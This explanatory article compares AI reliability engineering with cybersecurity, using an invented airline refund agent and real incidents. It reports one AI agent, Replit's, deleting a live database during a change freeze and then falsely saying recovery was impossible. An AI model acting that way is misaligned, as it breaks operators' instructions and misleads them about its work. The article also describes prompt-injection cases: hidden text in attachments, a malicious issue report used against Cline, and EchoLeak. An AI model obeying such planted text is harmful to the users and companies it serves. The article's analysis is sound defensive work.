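# Reliability and robustness engineering for AI systems, and how it differs from cybersecurity

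## What reliability, robustness and security mean for an AI system

Reliability and robustness engineering for AI systems aims to make an AI system do its job dependably, including when its data change, conditions are unusual, or someone feeds it inputs designed to cause errors. It draws on reliability engineering, which estimates and reduces failures in machines such as aircraft and power stations. It is also closely related to cybersecurity, which protects computer systems from attackers. AI reliability engineers and cybersecurity engineers often look after the same systems and use the same words to mean different things.

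Both fields deal with systems, which include a trained model, such as a language model, together with its data, tools, software, permissions and people. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, show why the difference between a model and a system matters with a failure in which each component, viewed separately, appears to have worked. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing.

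### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an airline runs an agent, meaning a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. The agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and starts each one with no memory of the others. It has four tools.

| Tool | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| Inbox | Read customers' messages and attachments |
| Booking database | Look up any booking, but change nothing |
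| Fraud flag | Mark a request as suspected fraud, which stops it and passes it to a member of staff |
| Payments | Send a refund of any amount, with no human approval |

A careful airline would not grant the last permission in that form. It makes the consequences of a mistake easy to follow.

### Four properties that come apart

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability, robustness, safety and security in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide that it is now revising. The definitions are in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, and most of the wording comes from an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022.

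- Reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given period and under given conditions.
- Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".
- A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment".
- A system is secure if it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability "through protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". In plainer words, outsiders cannot read it, alter it or knock it out of service.

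Reliability becomes measurable once it is a probability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use the definition of the American National Standards Institute: the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. Say the refund agent gets 99.99 percent of requests right and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of a whole month without a mistake is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, about 37 percent. An accuracy that looks close to perfect on a test still means at least one failure in nearly two months out of three. (Independence is a real assumption here. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that it breaks down when outcomes depend on one another through memory or tool use.)

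A version of the agent could have any one of the four properties and lack the other three. For example, a reliable version could meet the airline's limit of one wrong payment in 10,000 as long as receipts come in the current layout. But it makes more errors when the layout changes, its logs sit on a server with no password, and its one wrong payment can be large enough to empty the refund account. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make the general point that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its common failures are harmless and its rare ones are catastrophic.

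A system can also be robust without being reliable or secure, though this is a stranger case. An agent that handles seven in ten requests correctly, and still does when customers write in Portuguese or send blurred photographs, is robust because it has kept its level of performance. But that level is terrible, since it mishandles 3,000 requests a month, some of them at great cost, and the agent is insecure because the whole department shares one password. This example fits the definition of robustness better than NIST's commentary, which adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings and so brings robustness closer to safety.

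An agent with security alone has strict access controls that no intruder ever gets past, but it misreads the fare rules, does worse on every new type of ticket, and pays large sums to honest customers who aren't entitled to them. NIST lists "inaccurate but secure" systems among the undesirable ones. In a similar real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite, the airline's chatbot gave out wrong information about bereavement fares without any break-in.

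If the airline wanted only safety, it could take away the agent's payments tool and let it only draft refunds for a clerk to approve. No money would leave without the clerk's approval, even though the drafts are often wrong, unfamiliar attachments make them worse, and an intruder could shut the agent down.

Measurements on real models point the same way. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, funded a Stanford team that split reliability into five measurements. For a model that looks for tumours in medical images, they would be:

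- accuracy on images from the sensor that supplied the training data;
- accuracy on images from another hospital's sensor;
- the ability to notice a type of tumour that was absent from training;
- agreement between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right;
- resistance to images that someone has tampered with.

The team tested more than 500 models on three image tasks. Almost every change to the training improved one measurement and did little for the others. The main exception was starting from a model with broad earlier training, which could raise the combined score by more than 10 percent, mostly through better robustness, but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. These were image classifiers, so the numbers do not apply to an agent that reads letters and pays refunds. The results are still evidence against inferring one property from a good score on another. CSET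 also notes that NIST's wording leaves somebody to decide what "perform as required" means for a given system and which circumstances count.

Other authors draw the boundaries differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats robustness and safety as parts of reliability, along with consistency and predictability. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists three groups of meanings for "safety", which concern the state of the system, its adversaries, and the people who deal with it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. The agent with the approving clerk is a case where it is not necessary. *Safety and Robustness*, a reference entry on trustworthy AI, distinguishes safety from security by intent, so that safety covers accidental threats and security covers deliberate ones, but it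 notes that research on adversarial attacks has blurred the line. An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses in order to make the model err. NIST lists such inputs under security, although they test whether the model keeps performing.

### From fault to error to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides an older vocabulary that covers both accidents and attacks. A fault causes an error, which is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never affect the service because a check catches them or new data overwrite them.

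Machine learning researchers call any wrong answer an "error", which can cause confusion. In the 2004 vocabulary, a wrong answer is a failure of the model. Because the model is a component, its failure is in turn a fault in the larger system.

Suppose the refund agent's training examples included almost no codeshare tickets, which one airline sells for a flight that another operates. This gap is a fault that stays dormant until a customer asks about such a ticket. The model then mistakes the partner airline's price of $900 for the amount the customer paid, which was $400. The wrong amount in the agent's working record is the error. The failure occurs when the payments tool sends $900. Checking the amount against the booking would have stopped the error from becoming a failure.

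Now suppose a dishonest customer hides a line of white text in an attachment, instructing the agent to refund 900 dollars. This is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a language model was only meant to read. Avižienis and colleagues would class the hidden line as a malicious external fault, which they define as an attack. It succeeds only because the model tends to follow such instructions. That tendency is a vulnerability, their term for an internal fault that lets an external one do harm. The same wrong amount then appears in the same record as in the codeshare case, and the same check would catch it. The two cases differ in how the internal fault is activated. Honest customers run into the codeshare gap by chance, as often as they happen to hold such tickets, whereas an attacker looks for an input that works and can send it repeatedly.

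Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It includes availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security includes confidentiality and shares availability and integrity with dependability. Robustness is dependability with respect to external faults, whether accidental, such as a blurred photograph, or deliberate, such as a forged one. These overlaps are an argument for treating dependability and security in one scheme. Whether one profession should handle both is a separate dispute.

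The scheme took more than two decades to settle. A joint committee of two engineering bodies began work on the terminology in 1980, and a 1992 book added security and deliberate malicious faults. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the dependability community had realized that accidental faults were only part of its problem, while the security community had concentrated on confidentiality and needed to give more weight to integrity and availability.

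Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, applies the chain to trained models. Limits in the training data or the model's design leave the model with an insufficiency. When certain inputs, which Burton calls triggering conditions, expose that insufficiency, the model gives a wrong output. If the software downstream fails to compensate, the system does something unsafe. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's safety standard, argues that failure analysis need not change for learned components, because a fault in one can only raise the rate of incorrect outputs, and most software failures consist of incorrect outputs anyway. That explains why the chain transfers so easily. But the rate is measured over a particular set of inputs, and for a trained model the choice of set matters a great deal.

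### What training does and does not assure

A programmer writing refund software for an airline starts from a rule, such as a full refund for customers who cancel within 24 hours of booking. A colleague can read the rule, compare it with the airline's policy and work out what happens at 23 hours and 59 minutes. A trained model has no written rule to check. According to Burton, training data replace a detailed specification, and for all but the most trivial applications nobody could write down the correct output for every input. As *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) points out, the code can therefore be free of bugs while the network behaves incorrectly, for instance because the training set did not represent the task.

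Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The procedure looks for the parameters that make the average loss over a sample of examples as small as possible, where the loss is a score for how wrong an output is:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example input, $y_i$ the right answer to it, $f_{\theta}(x_i)$ the output of the model with parameters $\theta$, $L$ the loss and $n$ the number of examples. What the airline wants to know is the average loss over the requests that will actually arrive:

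$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\big[L(f_{\theta}(x),\, y)\big]$$

where $P$ is the probability distribution of those requests. The average over a fresh test sample is a good estimate of $R_P$ if the sample comes from $P$ and is large enough. A language model complicates this, since its developer first trained it on general text, and refund requests may enter only in later tuning or in testing. The logic still holds at the test. A pass rate on 2,000 test requests is an average, and it is evidence about requests like those 2,000.

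Burton likewise defines a system as acceptably safe if it meets its guarantees with at least a set minimum probability on inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions. Burton concedes that nobody can fully characterise the input distribution for a task as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. A model may well do better outside its sample than this suggests, as the Stanford results on broad earlier training indicate, but the average gives no assurance that it will.

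**Data that change.** Suppose the refund agent fails on 1 percent of ordinary requests and 40 percent of codeshare requests, and codeshare tickets make up 1 percent of the traffic. It fails 139 times a month. The airline then signs a partnership that raises codeshare tickets to 20 percent of the traffic. The agent now fails 880 times a month, although its parameters and code haven't changed. Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs in actual use the operational profile. A difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, or drift when it develops over time after deployment. NIST's list of ways in which AI risks differ from those of ordinary software includes training data that go stale and a need for more frequent maintenance.

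**Inputs chosen to be worst cases.** An attacker does not draw requests from $P$. The quantity that matters is the largest loss within the attacker's reach,

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_{\theta}(x'),\, y\big)$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker could send in place of an honest request $x$. If a wrong refund counts as 1 and a right one as 0, an average loss of 0.0001 is compatible with a maximum of 1. Imagine a phrasing so odd that honest customers hit on it once in 10,000 requests. It costs the airline one bad payment a month until a fraudster finds it and sends it 300 times.

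**Conditions too rare to affect the average.** A condition that arises with probability $p$ can add at most $p$ times the largest possible loss to the average. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a group booking for several hundred passengers, and the agent always pays the whole group's fare to whoever writes in. That adds one failure a month to the original 139, well within the usual monthly variation of about 12 either way. When training minimises the average loss, correcting this error gains almost nothing. Engineers can weight the loss by the money at stake, but this helps only if the sample contains such a booking, and a random sample of 5,000 requests has a 61 percent chance of containing none.

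## Which failures security practice covers and which it misses

A standard security programme begins with a list of assets, the things worth protecting. Engineers then identify the attackers who might want them and the vulnerabilities those attackers could exploit. They add controls, such as passwords and access limits, patch flaws as they are discovered, and respond to incidents when the controls fail.

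For the airline's refund agent, the assets would include the refund account and customers' bookings, and the likely attackers are fraudsters. The vulnerabilities include a model that tends to follow instructions hidden in attachments and a payments tool with no upper limit. The codeshare error, which pays honest customers $500 too much, would probably not be on any of these lists.

### Four real incidents

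The programme best fits the case of Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up a language model in December 2025 to sort problem reports filed on its public code repository. Anyone with an account on the hosting site could file a report, and the model could run commands on the machine it worked on, so instructions planted in a report could lead, in a few more steps, to the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. On February 17, 2026, somebody used one of those credentials to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on users' machines. The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

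Every step applies here. The asset was the credential, and the vulnerability was a model that read strangers' text and could run commands. Cline responded poorly. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on January 1, and Cline did nothing until he published it on February 9. The company then removed the vulnerable workflow within 30 minutes, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one working. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft to January 27, so ordinary security discipline, in this case a prompt answer to Khan, would probably have prevented it. Cline has since stopped using the model for this job and will limit any future automation there to reading, with no ability to run commands, but it never patched the model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

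Security practice also does well in an incident that had no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the development platform Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze in which Lemkin had forbidden any changes and, by SaaStr's count, given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025).

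SaaStr mostly blames the use of a single database for both development and live customers. Keeping the two separate is ordinary practice, and it protects live data whatever the reason for a destructive command. Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announcing automatic separation "to prevent this categorically". He also announced better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

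These controls limit what an agent can destroy when it ignores instructions. They provide no estimate of how often that will happen, and SaaStr doubts that they enforce a freeze. The false statement about recovery was a separate failure, which Replit addressed by giving the agent access to backup documentation. The agent said it ran the command because it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause because the same model generated the explanation.

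Security practice helps much less in the Air Canada case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused the claim. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees.

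The Air Canada case showed no sign of an intruder, an altered file or a leaked secret. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken "reasonable care" to make its chatbot accurate. Reasonable care might have meant comparing the chatbot's answers with the fare policy, but a security programme built around attackers has no reason to include that test. Of the usual security practices, incident response came closest to helping. Three days after Moffatt sent in a screenshot, an employee conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The case is good evidence that failures happen without attackers, but it is poor evidence about language models because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. It may have been a fixed script, in which case somebody could have corrected the sentence permanently.

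The Deloitte case did involve language models. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm to review the computer system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The firm's July 2025 report cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). The review cost 440,000 Australian dollars. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI tools to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. One tool ran in a private cloud so that outsiders could not read the prompts or answers. Staff had been trained to check outputs against sources, and their review corrected some errors but missed others.

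Nothing in the letter suggests that the confidentiality control failed, but that control was irrelevant to whether a cited book existed. Integrity in NIST's account of security depends on preventing unauthorized access and use. Here authorized staff were using approved software for a task that the client had not been told about, so the invented reference does not fit that account, even though one could call it a loss of integrity. Correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that the department learned of the errors on August 22, when a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns. It later demanded 97,587.11 dollars back. Deloitte's corrected report needed further corrections in February 2026, according to the page for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

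In all four incidents, someone outside the company responsible noticed the problem or reported it first. This is partly a selection effect, because failures that a company catches itself seldom make the news.

### Failures without an attacker

Pan and colleagues classify the Air Canada and Deloitte cases as reliability failures, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the Replit case to motivate its reliability measurements. The argument for a separate discipline is that a programme organized around attackers will overlook such failures. Incident stories support this argument only partly, because they show that a kind of failure exists but not how common it is. Nobody recorded how many times people used the systems without trouble. Pan and colleagues therefore use the stories to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them.

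Security engineers can argue that their field already covers accidents. NIST's glossary definition of a threat source includes a situation that "may accidentally trigger a vulnerability". West Virginia University's *Taxonomy of Threat Sources*, part of a security standard for its staff, lists accidental sources alongside adversarial ones. The EU's Cybersecurity Act also covers unintentional causes (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*), but the later AI Act assigns those causes to robustness.

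The security engineers are right about the definitions, but listing a threat does not test for it. West Virginia University characterizes attackers by their capability, intent and targeting, but accidental sources only by their range of effects. Its accidental entry covers mistakes that people make in their everyday duties. The airline could stretch that entry to include "agent overpays on codeshare tickets". It would still need to test the agent on a few hundred codeshare requests with known right answers and count its mistakes, which a security team could do.

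### Flaws without a patch

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C, one of its technical directors. It warns security professionals against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, which many of them find natural.

Databases take commands in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a web page field, such as the one for a surname, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as a command. The attack is nearly 30 years old. Programmers can prevent it with parameterized queries, which send the command and the surname separately so that the database treats the surname as data whatever it contains. After a decade of break-ins, better defaults spread, and SQL injection is now rare on websites.

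A language model has no comparable separation between instructions and data. The refund agent's software joins the airline's instructions and the customer's letter into one text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Developers can mark the letter as data, train the model to prioritize the airline's instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C thinks these methods impose a distinction that the technology lacks, so it is "very possible" that no method will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterized queries prevent SQL injection.

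David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can normally repair such a program. If they cannot repair the model, they have to make attacks less likely and less damaging, mainly through fixed rules outside the model that limit its actions. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

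Partial protection is much weaker than fixing the root cause because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the airline's defences stop 99 of every 100 attempts to extract a false refund. A fraudster who makes 300 attempts can expect three successes, and has a 95 percent chance of at least one if the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. A parameterized query would reduce the expected number of successes to zero, however many attempts the attacker made.

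Patching is still useful for AI systems. In June 2025, SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft had fixed a critical flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker obtain private data without any action by the user. But Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described the attack as a variant of one already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft's fix blocked one form of the attack, but the underlying weakness remained in other systems that combine the same features.

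The NCSC essay is often persuasive about models but much less persuasive as a case for a separate discipline. David C, who wrote it, is a security official, and the remedies (restricted privileges, logging, and acceptance that some risk remains) are familiar to security engineers. The essay also offers a judgement about current language models, not a proof about every possible design. It does establish that a team can't treat prompt injection as solved once it has installed a fix. The team has to keep measuring how often attacks succeed and decide how much loss it can bear.

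### Failure as a rate

Security teams track many flaws by version. For example, the advisory on Cline's altered package, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, lists version 2.3.0 as affected and 2.4.0 as patched, so users of 2.3.0 know to upgrade.

The refund agent's errors do not fit an advisory that lists affected versions in one column and patched versions in another. Of the agent's 139 failures a month, 99 are on ordinary requests and 40 on codeshare tickets. If the airline retrained the model with more codeshare examples, codeshare failures might fall to 5 a month while ordinary failures rose to 119. Total failures would fall to 124, but the agent would do slightly worse on the ordinary requests that most customers make. The drop of 15 is also close to the normal monthly variation, so the airline could not tell from one month's totals that the average had improved. To compare the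 versions, it would need a larger sample, a separate count for each type of ticket, and a judgment about which errors matter most.

Deloitte's review process likewise caught some invented references and missed others, so the useful measure is the proportion it catches. In November, Fortune (2025) reported a similar allegation about a Deloitte report for a government in Canada. Two cases suggest that the problem recurs, but calculating a rate would require the number of reports that Deloitte prepared in the same way.

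The argument has two limits. The first is that some failures of AI systems are plain defects. Replit's shared database was one, and the Air Canada chatbot's error would have been another if the sentence had been scripted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* distinguishes an agent that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Engineers can find and block the particular tasks, much as they would fix a bug, but for random failures they have only a rate to work with. The second limit is that reliability engineers already work with failure rates. So although the argument is a strong one for security practice needing help, it is only weak support for the claim that the help must come from a new field.

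### Where to draw the boundary

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Lai and Spring argue against treating AI as a special case because "AI is a type of software system." They argue that manufacturers should treat their customers' security as a core business requirement throughout a product's life, and that AI systems should be secure to use as delivered. In October 2023, CISA and its international partners extended their secure-by-design guidance to makers of AI systems and models (CISA, 2023).

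The Replit case is good evidence for Lai and Spring's view. It had not occurred to SaaStr that its development and live databases were the same. If Replit had followed the principle from the start, SaaStr would not have needed to know. But a secure product can still give wrong answers, and the principle would not have corrected the wrong answer about the bereavement fare.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertain inputs, goals, training data or conditions, and security as resisting deliberate attacks. Security in this account requires an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The paper puts resistance to ordinary changes in data under safety, and adversarial inputs, including prompt injection, under security.

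A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the division between reliability and security. Noise on the line might corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and checks whether the numbers match. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an attacker who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Alice needs a message authentication code to detect Eve's changes, because the code depends on a secret key that only Alice and Bob share.

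The example also shows a weakness in the division. An authentication code detects both accidental corruption and tampering, so when it doesn't match, Bob can't tell which has happened. The airline has the same problem when $900 leaves the refund account for a $400 ticket. The cause could be a codeshare error or a hidden line of white text, and staff have to stop the payments before they can find out. Motive may remain unclear long afterwards. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes the Cline evidence as consistent with a security researcher's demonstration rather than a malicious campaign. It is therefore reasonable to choose defences in advance according to intent, but not to rely on intent when deciding whom to call during an incident.

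*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) instead places adversarial robustness within safety, as Lin and colleagues note. This is practical because a team that trains and tests a model for blurred receipts already has most of what it needs to test it on forged ones. However, such a team may know little about how fraudsters work.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) call for organizations to manage the two together. According to Lin and colleagues, the paper observes that the safety and security communities grew up separately and define their terms inconsistently. It also argues that safety often depends on security, because an attacker can disable a system's safety measures. Lin and colleagues accept much of this and also call for joint risk management, but want to keep the two sets of goals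 distinct.

Another reason to manage both kinds of failure together is that a defence against one can worsen the other. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model to resist attacks may reduce its accuracy on harmless inputs. The refund agent would have a similar problem with a filter that stopped every letter containing a payment instruction. A security team judged only on fraud would consider the filter a success because it caught some fraudsters, even though it also blocked every customer who wrote "please refund the full fare to my card".

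Another objection is that safety engineering already does this work under its own name. Lin and colleagues take their general notion of safety, protection from unintentional harm through design, from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which predates today's language models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also derives its four dimensions from practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control. Pan and colleagues conclude that the established methods still apply once engineers reinterpret some terms. For example, a repair may mean retraining a model, and exposure may mean hours of tasks or numbers of tool calls. They also see an urgent need for new measurements and guardrails. This work doesn't need a new name, but it does require people who know both the old methods and how trained models behave.

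The most serious objection to separating reliability from security is that neither team may take responsibility for some failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves adversarial attacks out of its evaluation, which is sensible for one study. But an airline that divided its teams the same way would rely on its security staff to handle prompt injection, which David C finds many experienced web-security professionals misunderstand. Each team could then assume that the other was testing the agent on hostile attachments. Pan and colleagues avoid this gap by including adversarial conditions in the operating envelope, the written statement of the circumstances in which a system is meant to work. A reliability claim then has to cover those conditions, whoever runs the tests.

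On balance, the incidents support separate skills more strongly than separate departments. An organization needs people who can count errors on legitimate requests and people who can anticipate what attackers will do. Adversarial inputs require both skills, so the organization should name one owner for them. The cause of a failure is a better guide to the work than the intent behind it, because the cause determines what evidence to collect and which remedy might work.

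| Cause | Example | Evidence to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixed content or code | Air Canada's chatbot, if it was a script | One example that anyone can reproduce | Correct it once and check it against the policy |
| Excessive access | Replit's agent and the live database | A review of permissions, before any incident | Separate the systems, restrict access and keep backups |
| Exposed credential | Cline's publishing credential | Access logs and unexpected releases | Revoke it and test that it no longer works |
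| Model errors on honest inputs | Deloitte's invented references; codeshare refunds | Failures counted over a known number of uses | Improve the model, check outputs against a source and keep counting |
| Changed conditions | The refund agent after the airline's new partnership | Error rates and the mix of requests, before and after | Retest, then retrain or narrow the agent's job |
| Model follows planted instructions | Cline's report sorter; white text in an attachment | Repeated attempts by testers who adapt; logs of failed actions | Limit what the model can do, reduce the success rate, or do without the model |
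| Not yet known | A $900 refund on a $400 ticket | The full input, the agent's actions and the booking record | Stop payments and preserve the records, then investigate both accident and attack |

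## Defining failure and the conditions the system must handle

Suppose a supplier tells the airline that its refund agent is 99 percent reliable. The number could come from a test that checked only amounts, so that paying the right sum to a stranger counted as a success. It could also come from a month with no codeshare tickets, or from a model that the supplier has since replaced. Pan and colleagues therefore accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The evidence must apply to the exact configuration in use, so if the airline changes the agent's instructions, model or tools, it must retest whatever the change affects.

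*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* questions whether anyone can meet these conditions yet. An agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so its failures, mix of tasks and operating conditions are all ill-defined. The paper proposes starting to measure behaviour while the definitions mature. This describes a general-purpose assistant fairly, but the refund agent has a narrower job, and an airline can at least list the kinds of ticket it sells. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) limit their work to agents with narrow jobs because precise requirements are hard to write for anything broader.

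### Writing the failure definition

A wrong outcome, such as a refund of the wrong amount, is an obvious failure. Pan and colleagues also want the definition of failure to cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorized actions and privacy breaches. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has an example from airline customer service. A caller volunteers a booking reference, and the agent changes the booking without verifying the caller's identity. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but anyone who guessed a reference could get a booking changed the same way.

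Failures also differ in severity. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four severity classes from MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard widely used in defence, and attaches a response to each. The airline could define these classes as follows, choosing its own dollar limits.

| Class | Refund agent's failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Wrong payments total more than $20,000, or the agent reveals many customers' bookings | Stop all automatic payments |
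| Critical | One refund is wrong by $100 or more, or the agent pays without checking identity | A member of staff reviews the case before anyone relies on it |
| Marginal | A refund is wrong by less than $100, or the agent flags an honest customer as a fraudster | Staff check a regular sample |
| Negligible | The reply misspells the customer's name | Log it automatically |

Boston and colleagues tried their classes on 220 runs of an early-stage system that processes audit documents. Fixed rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, which cut the number people had to review 43-fold. However, the documents were synthetic, and the monitors could not distinguish those with planted errors from clean ones, so the experiment is poor evidence that reviewers saw the right cases.

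The airline also needs a rule for requests that the agent passes to staff. Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and refers the case to a person. By that standard alone, an agent that referred everything would get a perfect score. The airline should therefore list the grounds for a correct referral: the request is outside the envelope, the records conflict, or the refund exceeds $500 (the supervisor's limit in one of the examples in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). A referral on one of those grounds is a success, and any other referral is a marginal failure. If 800 of the month's 10,000 requests meet one of the grounds, an agent that refers all 10,000 has 9,200 marginal failures.

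The agent can currently pass a request to staff only by using the fraud flag, so it would have to mark an honest customer with a confusing ticket as a suspected fraudster. The airline should add a way to refer requests to staff without flagging fraud.

### Writing the envelope

According to Pan and colleagues, the envelope specifies the intended users, the inputs, the assumptions about tools, the changes to expect and the hostile conditions. A first draft for the refund agent might look like this.

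| Part | The agent must handle | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Passengers who write in English, Spanish or Portuguese | Other languages: refer |
| Tickets | Individual tickets for the airline's own flights | Codeshare and group bookings: refer |
| Attachments | PDFs and photographs of up to 10 pages, including blurred ones | Unreadable files: refer |
| Tools | Timeouts in up to 1 in 50 calls to the payments tool | More frequent timeouts: suspend payments |
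| Changes | New fare rules that the airline has already tested | Untested fare rules: refer affected tickets |
| Hostile inputs | False claims and hidden instructions in messages or attachments | None: the agent must handle any it receives |

Codeshare tickets cause 40 of the agent's 139 monthly failures, so the airline might exclude them from the envelope. While they make up 1 percent of the traffic, excluding them would add only 100 referrals a month. After the new partnership, it would add 2,000, and the airline might prefer to retrain the model. The airline must also be able to enforce the exclusion. If the agent fails to recognise a codeshare ticket and pays the wrong amount, the airline should count a failure, even though the ticket was outside the envelope. Otherwise a supplier could improve its score by shrinking the envelope after every mistake.

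The security team's counterpart to the envelope is a threat model, a list of the assets, attackers and vulnerabilities that a security programme starts from. It would not normally cover a change in the fare rules or the frequency of timeouts, and would set no standard for serving honest customers.

The envelope doesn't cover someone who steals the payment credentials and empties the account without sending the agent a request. It also describes conditions, with little about what attackers want or how they adapt. The current frequency of hidden instructions is a poor basis for a target because a fraudster can raise it overnight. A better target limits how often attacks succeed when testers know the defences and can make several hundred attempts. The testers can draw their attacks from the threat model.

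### Failure mode and effects analysis

Once the airline has decided what counts as a failure, it can look for ways failures might arise. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from individual components or functions, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains, whereas some other methods work back from an unwanted event. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, an article from health services research, lists the usual steps. A team chooses a high-risk process, brings in people from several disciplines, draws the process as a flowchart, and identifies possible failures with their causes and effects. It then scores each failure to decide which to tackle first.

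At the airline, the team might include a fare specialist, a payments engineer, a fraud investigator and a refund clerk. The steps in the flowchart would be reading the message, looking up the booking, applying the fare rules and sending the money. Here are three rows they might write, all for a $400 ticket.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Warning sign | Remedy for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
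| Wrong fare rule | The airline has halved the refund on this ticket, but the agent still retrieves the old policy | Pays $400 instead of $200 | Errors on a fixed set of requests with known answers | Remove the old policy and retest |
| Double refund | The payments tool sends the money but times out before confirming, so the agent tries again | Pays $800 instead of $400 | More tool errors; two payments on one booking | Look up the payment's status before retrying |
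| Refund triggered by hidden text | White text in an attachment tells the agent to refund $900 | Pays $900 instead of $400 | The file contains text that a reader cannot see | Screen attachments and train the model, both only partly effective |

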